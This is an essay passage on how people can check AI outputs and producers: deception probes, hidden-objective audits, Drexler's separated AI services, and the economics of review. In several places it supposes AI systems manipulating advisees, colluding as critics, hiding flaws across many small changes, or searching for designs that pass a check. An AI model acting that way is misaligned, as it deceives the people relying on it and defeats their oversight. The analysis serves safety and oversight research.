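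A model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader can tell less from it about what the model is doing. This leaves people with less evidence that Astra isn't hiding anything, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding something. If developers came to trust an earlier model by reading its reasoning, that trust doesn't automatically extend to a model whose reasoning is less informative.

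Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained a simple detector on examples of a model instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

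If one answer in 100,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain ten deceptive ones, and the probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 false alarms. People would have to investigate each alarm, probably by checking the answer itself. More fundamentally, researchers can train and test a probe only on lies they already know about. To trust it on a superintelligence's answers, they must assume that deception looks similar inside that network, so this method too depends on generalizing from cases people can check to cases they can't.

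### Checking the producer instead

People who accept an AI's design because the AI is honest, instead of checking the design, still have to establish that the AI is honest. No number of honest answers can prove that it never deceives them, because that claim covers every answer it could give.

The producer can still be the better thing to check. One AI may produce millions of outputs, so it can be worth spending months examining it. People can examine it in ways that nobody can examine a doctor, by running copies of it in thousands of situations and studying its training data. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to its internals and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send it messages and read its replies, did not. The researchers had planted the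 objective, and the model was much less capable than those Yudkowsky worries about, but the experiment shows that this kind of inspection can succeed.

Honesty alone isn't enough, because an honest producer can be wrong. If Thomas Midgley's customers had been able to read his mind, they would have found that he sincerely believed his refrigerant was safe, and it would still have damaged the ozone layer. People also need to know that an AI is competent at the task, and they usually learn this from earlier results that somebody could check.

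How much people need to know about a producer depends on what they can check in the product. The reader of a Lean proof needs to know almost nothing about its author. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose code review would catch innocent mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs. The employer needs to know only that the programmer isn't hiding bugs, not that she is brilliant or never makes mistakes. Together, a modest check of the code and modest knowledge of the programmer can justify confidence that neither could alone. Soares's biologists have a harder task, because their review of the DNA might miss innocent mistakes too.

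## Is the link between usefulness and danger built in or avoidable?

People who have examined an AI's output and its producer will rarely be certain about either, but they still have to decide whether to use the output. Suppose the output brings a gain V if it is sound and a loss L if it is flawed, and that it is flawed with probability p. A check costs c, passes every sound output and wrongly passes a share m of flawed ones. If people use whatever passes the check, the expected value is

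(1 − p)V − pmL − c.

Suppose a good output is worth 100, using a bad one loses 10,000, 5% of outputs are bad, and checking an output uses up 5. If the check misses 10% of bad outputs, the expected value is 95 − 50 − 5 = 40. If it misses half of them, the expected value is 95 − 250 − 5 = −160. The break-even miss rate is 18%, and people should not use the output if their check misses more than that.

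In these terms, the claim that useful outputs are dangerous requires m or L to rise steeply with V. If V and L both double, the break-even miss rate rises only from 18% to 18.5%. If V grows tenfold and L a hundredfold, it falls to about 1.9%. If L is a billion, which is closer to the disasters Yudkowsky has in mind, it falls to about two in a million.

Knowing that the producer is reliable can make up for a poor check. If people have good reason to think that only one output in 200 is flawed, the expected value is 69.5 even if the check misses half of the flawed outputs.

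The link between usefulness and danger is built in if every output with a large enough V brings a large L or m whatever people do, and avoidable if the link depends on which outputs people ask for, how they check them and how they use them.

### Novelty without danger, and danger without novelty

The formula doesn't measure how new an output is. A new theorem may be very valuable yet do almost no harm if it turns out to be false, unless someone relies on it for something like encryption.

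Routine code can do far more damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an ordinary software update that made its program look for a twenty-first input value when it had only twenty. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The update contained no knowledge that people lacked, and any programmer could have understood the mistake in a minute. But the company's automatic check had passed the update, and the company sent it to all its customers at once.

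L therefore depends on both what an output contains and how people use it. A medicine that could eventually help a billion patients can harm only a few dozen volunteers in its first trial, so V can be enormous while the loss risked at the start is small. CrowdStrike could have limited its loss in the same way by updating a few thousand computers first.

These cases show that novelty and danger are different things. Yudkowsky can accept that, because his argument is about outputs that greatly change the world, and an output powerful enough to do that much good might also be able to do as much harm.

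### Why the link might be built in

An ambitious output has more effects than a modest one, and they pass through bodies, markets and ecosystems that nobody has fully described. The output is safe only if all of its effects are safe. Suppose each effect independently has a 0.1% chance of being a disaster that the check misses. An output with ten effects has about a 1% chance of causing an undetected disaster, and an output with a thousand has about a 63% chance.

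A hostile AI makes this worse because it can search for flaws that the checker misses. Suppose a check misses only one flawed design in a thousand, but the AI can predict which ones. If it goes through 3,000 flawed designs, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that will pass. The check will then almost always pass the flawed design the AI submits, even though it catches nearly all ordinary ones. The AI's ability to search through so many designs makes it useful and also lets it defeat the check.

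Yudkowsky argues in item 8 of the MIRI list that developers can't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, because the best methods for solving the problems people want solved also solve problems they don't want solved. He says that, in the same way, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. In item 9 he compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

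Each argument has a good reply. Many valuable outputs can affect the world only in limited ways. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, for example, could only rank machines that another system had already found suitable, so it had few ways to do harm. A hostile AI cannot search for designs that pass a check if the check depends on random numbers it has not seen, although it may be able to predict human reviewers quite well. And even if people cannot restrict what an AI would be able to do, they can restrict what it is connected to, and so withhold the means it would need to do harm.

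Yudkowsky answers that these replies do not cover the outputs that matter most to him. He knows of no narrow channel that leads to a pivotal act, and he describes an AI that can persuade its operators as already connected to the world.

But he thinks the problem is probably solvable in principle. He writes at the start of his list that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also thinks they could work out the methods themselves with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He claims, however, that they will not do so in time and on the first attempt that counts. On his account, then, the danger comes from haste and the lack of second chances as well as from the outputs.

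### Separating proposals from decisions

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can have superintelligent help without handing control to a single superintelligent agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of many AI services, each built for a bounded task. In his example of engineering design, separate systems and people do different parts of the work.

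1. A system discusses with people what they want to build.
2. Another turns their wishes into technical specifications.
3. Design systems generate candidates, simulate them and score them against the specifications.
4. Competing designers offer alternatives, and independent critics look for flaws and unwanted effects.
5. People choose among the designs that survive, knowing their expected costs, benefits and risks.
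6. Other systems watch what happens in use, and designers learn from the results.

The separation is meant to remove an AI's reasons to mislead people. Suppose an AI adviser knows of a plan worth 10 that people would accept half the time, and a plan worth 6 that it could talk them into 95% of the time. If its developers train it to achieve results, it does better by promoting the worse plan, which has an expected value of 5.7 (0.95 × 6) compared with 5 (0.5 × 10) for the better one. Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well it would work if people accepted it. The better plan then scores 10 and the worse plan 6, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

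He also thinks people can prevent the AIs from conspiring. Collusion is hard when there are many participants with different histories and information, when one defector can expose the plot, and when nobody can see what most of the others do. Developers can create these conditions, and can also use copies that keep no memory from one problem to the next. If each critic would independently expose a dangerous design 10% of the time, 50 critics would miss it only about 0.5% of the time. Many weak critics can therefore be enough if they are independent, but AI systems trained on similar data may not be.

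Drexler uses machine translation to argue that useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones. A good translator needs broad knowledge, including chemistry, sport, history and human motives, but uses it only for the narrow task of turning one text into another. Unlike translation, however, Soares's protein factory requires devising something new, and people can't judge the result the way those fluent in both languages can judge a translation.

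Under this proposal, people still can't check the final designs themselves, and must choose among the survivors by relying on the critics' reports. Drexler grants that human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm. He also acknowledges that such services would make it easier to build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid, and that no sharp line divides the two. Developers have since put much of their effort into general models that act as agents, so they would have to impose his separation of roles on purpose.

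### Asking for outputs that people can check

Users can also ask for something less valuable that is easier to check. Suppose the AI in the opening example can supply a simpler design worth 60 instead of 100, and reviewers miss only 1% of flaws in designs of that kind. If everything else stays the same, the simpler design has an expected value of 57 − 5 − 5 = 47, compared with 40 for the design worth 100.

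Christiano's policy is to send back a program he cannot judge and ask for another. Under this policy, a user needs only one design that does the job and that she can check. To show that the link between usefulness and danger is built in, somebody would have to show that no possible design meets both conditions. Nobody has proved this for any large class of valuable outputs. Yudkowsky can point out that people have looked for a safe, weak pivotal act and not found one, which is some evidence but not a proof.

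The biologists in Soares's example could require the AI to use only genes whose effects they know, in a strain of bacteria that dies outside the laboratory. They could also ask for a protein factory they can assemble and test in stages. These conditions would remove many ways for the DNA to do harm, but they might also make the design worthless if the factory works only because of an effect biologists have not discovered. Whether a checkable alternative exists depends on the case.

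Programmers already set up AI work so that it can be checked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where an AI agent cannot publish a page or write to the live database. The agent can only submit a list of changes in a fixed format, and software tests the list before a person sees it. The book's rule is that people should lose less by checking the work than by accepting it uncritically. It cites experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of a mistake. Explanations from the AI helped when they made checking easier.

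An easily checked format is safer only if the flaws show up in it. A list of changes makes a deleted line easy to see, but a hostile agent could spread a flaw over twenty changes that each look harmless.

### Does checking have to fail above some complexity?

Checkers have limited time and memory, but designs can be arbitrarily complicated. It seems to follow that for any checker, some designs are too complicated to check, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will produce them.

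An output can be very large and still be checkable. A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof far longer than any person could read, because it checks one step at a time. Other designs are hard to check because their parts affect one another. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, which is too many for a person to check one by one. If the designer connects each part to only four others, there are 2,000 connections to inspect, and doubling the number of parts doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. People can fly in airliners with millions of parts partly because engineers limit the connections between parts in this way.

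The saving is real only if the parts have no other effects on each other, unlike the logic cells in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit. Engineers prevent such effects in ordinary digital chips, for instance by treating a range of voltages as the same 0 or 1. Nobody has done the same for living cells or financial markets, so the objection from complexity is much stronger for biology and economics than for computing.

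AI may also help people check more advanced outputs than they could check alone. A system that can design a new molecule might be able to design a quick laboratory test for its dangers, and Drexler expects competing critics to remain useful even at superintelligent levels. But checking does not automatically improve when generation does, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. The test may also come from the same AI that people are trying to check.

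So any given checker probably fails at some level of complexity. The argument doesn't show what that level is, or whether a cure for cancer would exceed it. It also doesn't show that people have to ask for designs that complex when simpler ones would do.

### The "safe-but-useless" tradeoff

People who accept only checkable outputs give up some valuable ones, and their rivals may not. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. In item 5 of the MIRI list, he notes that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but building one would not stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He expects that two years after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will too.

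Suppose six developers each run an independent 10% risk of disaster by using AI designs they cannot check. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If one developer holds back, it gives up its whole gain and lowers the risk only to 41%. If all six hold back, the risk from this source disappears. Each developer therefore has a reason to go ahead that it would not have if it could count on the others to hold back.

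On this view, even if every output could be useful without being dangerous, usefulness and danger would still go together in practice because careful developers lose to less careful ones. Drexler thinks the competitive pressure is weaker than it looks for the most important decisions. People will hand over control where speed matters, as in guiding missiles or trading shares, but high-level strategy usually leaves time to think. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and leaders can choose among them without falling behind. He expects senior officials to keep this authority because giving it up would carry a growing risk for a shrinking benefit.

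His argument covers a few large decisions, each worth a leader's time. But much of what developers want from AI is large amounts of ordinary research, programming and design work, and checking every piece would take most of the time they hoped to save.

### How much does checking slow people down?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with human experts on tasks from the experts' professions. The simplest measure of the time saved divides the expert's time by the model's, which leaves out the time spent checking the model's work. The paper also reports a more realistic measure, in which an expert reviews the model's draft and does the task herself if the draft isn't good enough.

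*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reworks the figures. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If experts review every draft and redo the other 61% from scratch, a task takes an average of

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If unsatisfactory drafts take no time at all to fix, the work goes 3.56 times as fast. A better model would move the result towards this upper limit but could hardly raise it. Even if a model produced drafts instantly, experts could not work more than about 3.7 times as fast, unless reviewing itself became quicker.

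The same figures give a rough idea of what a firm gains by skipping the review.

| Speed compared with an expert working alone | If bad drafts cost nothing to fix | If experts redo bad drafts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review every draft | 3.56 times | 1.12 times |
| Nobody reviews the drafts | 90 times | 1.6 times |
| Advantage of skipping review | 25 times | 1.4 times |

The figure of 1.6 assumes that firms discover bad drafts without review and have to redo them, but that the drafts do no other damage. A firm that has to repair the damage from its mistakes therefore gains much less by skipping review than one that doesn't. The numbers also come from office work with GPT-5, a model from 2025. Reviewing a report is probably much easier than reviewing a new scientific idea, and the advantage of skipping review could be larger or smaller in AI research.

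In the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to acceptance. That delay is not large for a single change, but each reviewer also had about twice as many changes to review as before. To keep up, the company let work skip human review and began letting AI programs approve some changes automatically.

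Other evidence from programming supports this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, and another study that found many AI-written changes received no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes people made with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

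Skipping a review can be sensible when another check follows. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) measured an AI reviewer that read small program changes before the automatic tests ran. The reviewer added 5.6 seconds to each good change and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than about 39% of the changes were faulty. The tests would have dealt with the faulty changes anyway. In the opening example, no other check follows, and an undetected flaw leads to a loss of 10,000. There, a check that costs 5 and catches 90% of flaws is worth having even if only one output in 1,800 is flawed.

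### Who pays for a missed flaw?

A firm that bears only part of the loss has less reason to check. Suppose the firm in the opening example would pay 1% of the loss, or 100, and others would pay the rest. Its own expected value is 95 − 0.5 − 5 = 89.5 with the check and 95 − 5 = 90 without it, so it does slightly better by not checking. But for everyone together, using the unchecked output has an expected value of 95 − 500 = −405.

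Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. In their model the cost of checking a task is

w × t / S,

where w is the checker's pay, t is the time until the truth about the output comes out, and S is the checker's experience. The waiting time counts as a cost because somebody remains responsible for a mistake for as long as it stays hidden. A programming error that a computer reveals in milliseconds is cheap to check by this measure, and an investment that takes years to succeed or fail is very expensive. Greater experience lowers the cost only if pay doesn't rise just as fast.

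As computing power grows, AI can do more tasks for less than a person's wage. Some of these tasks cost more to check than anyone will spend, but firms still have a reason to use AI for them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". They think chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code were the first AI products to become popular because people could check the results in seconds.

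They also expect a shortage of good checkers, because people learn to judge work by doing it. In their equations, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and practice. If AI takes over the routine work and cuts that time from 60% to 20% of the total, experience eventually falls to a third of its old level, and checking costs three times as much at the same pay. Firms could prevent this by paying junior staff to practise on simulated cases.

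The model's prediction that the gap between doing and checking will keep widening follows largely from its assumptions. In the model, computing power can grow without limit but human time can't, and AI checkers carry a heavy penalty because they share the blind spots of the AI they check. If AI producers learned to supply proofs or quick tests with their work, t would fall and the gap could narrow. The model explains well why firms might leave outputs unchecked, but it doesn't measure how often they will.

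*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI to use and how much to spend on verification, such as hidden tests that stop an AI from getting credit for code that only appears to work. Firms that face no common risk can verify too much, in which case a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. If firms share a risk, extra verification also makes losses less likely. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps even in some cases where only adding verification would not. By this reasoning, a firm that wants to be safer should consider using less AI and checking it better.

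There is also a weaker pressure toward safety, because careful firms may win customers. Catalini and colleagues think that as AI output becomes cheap, firms will compete on whether people can trust it, and that insurers and buyers will pay for verified work. This is more likely where failures are frequent enough for buyers to notice which firms cause them. It is much less likely for a flaw that stays hidden for decades, or for a disaster so rare that careless firms have the same record as careful ones until it happens.
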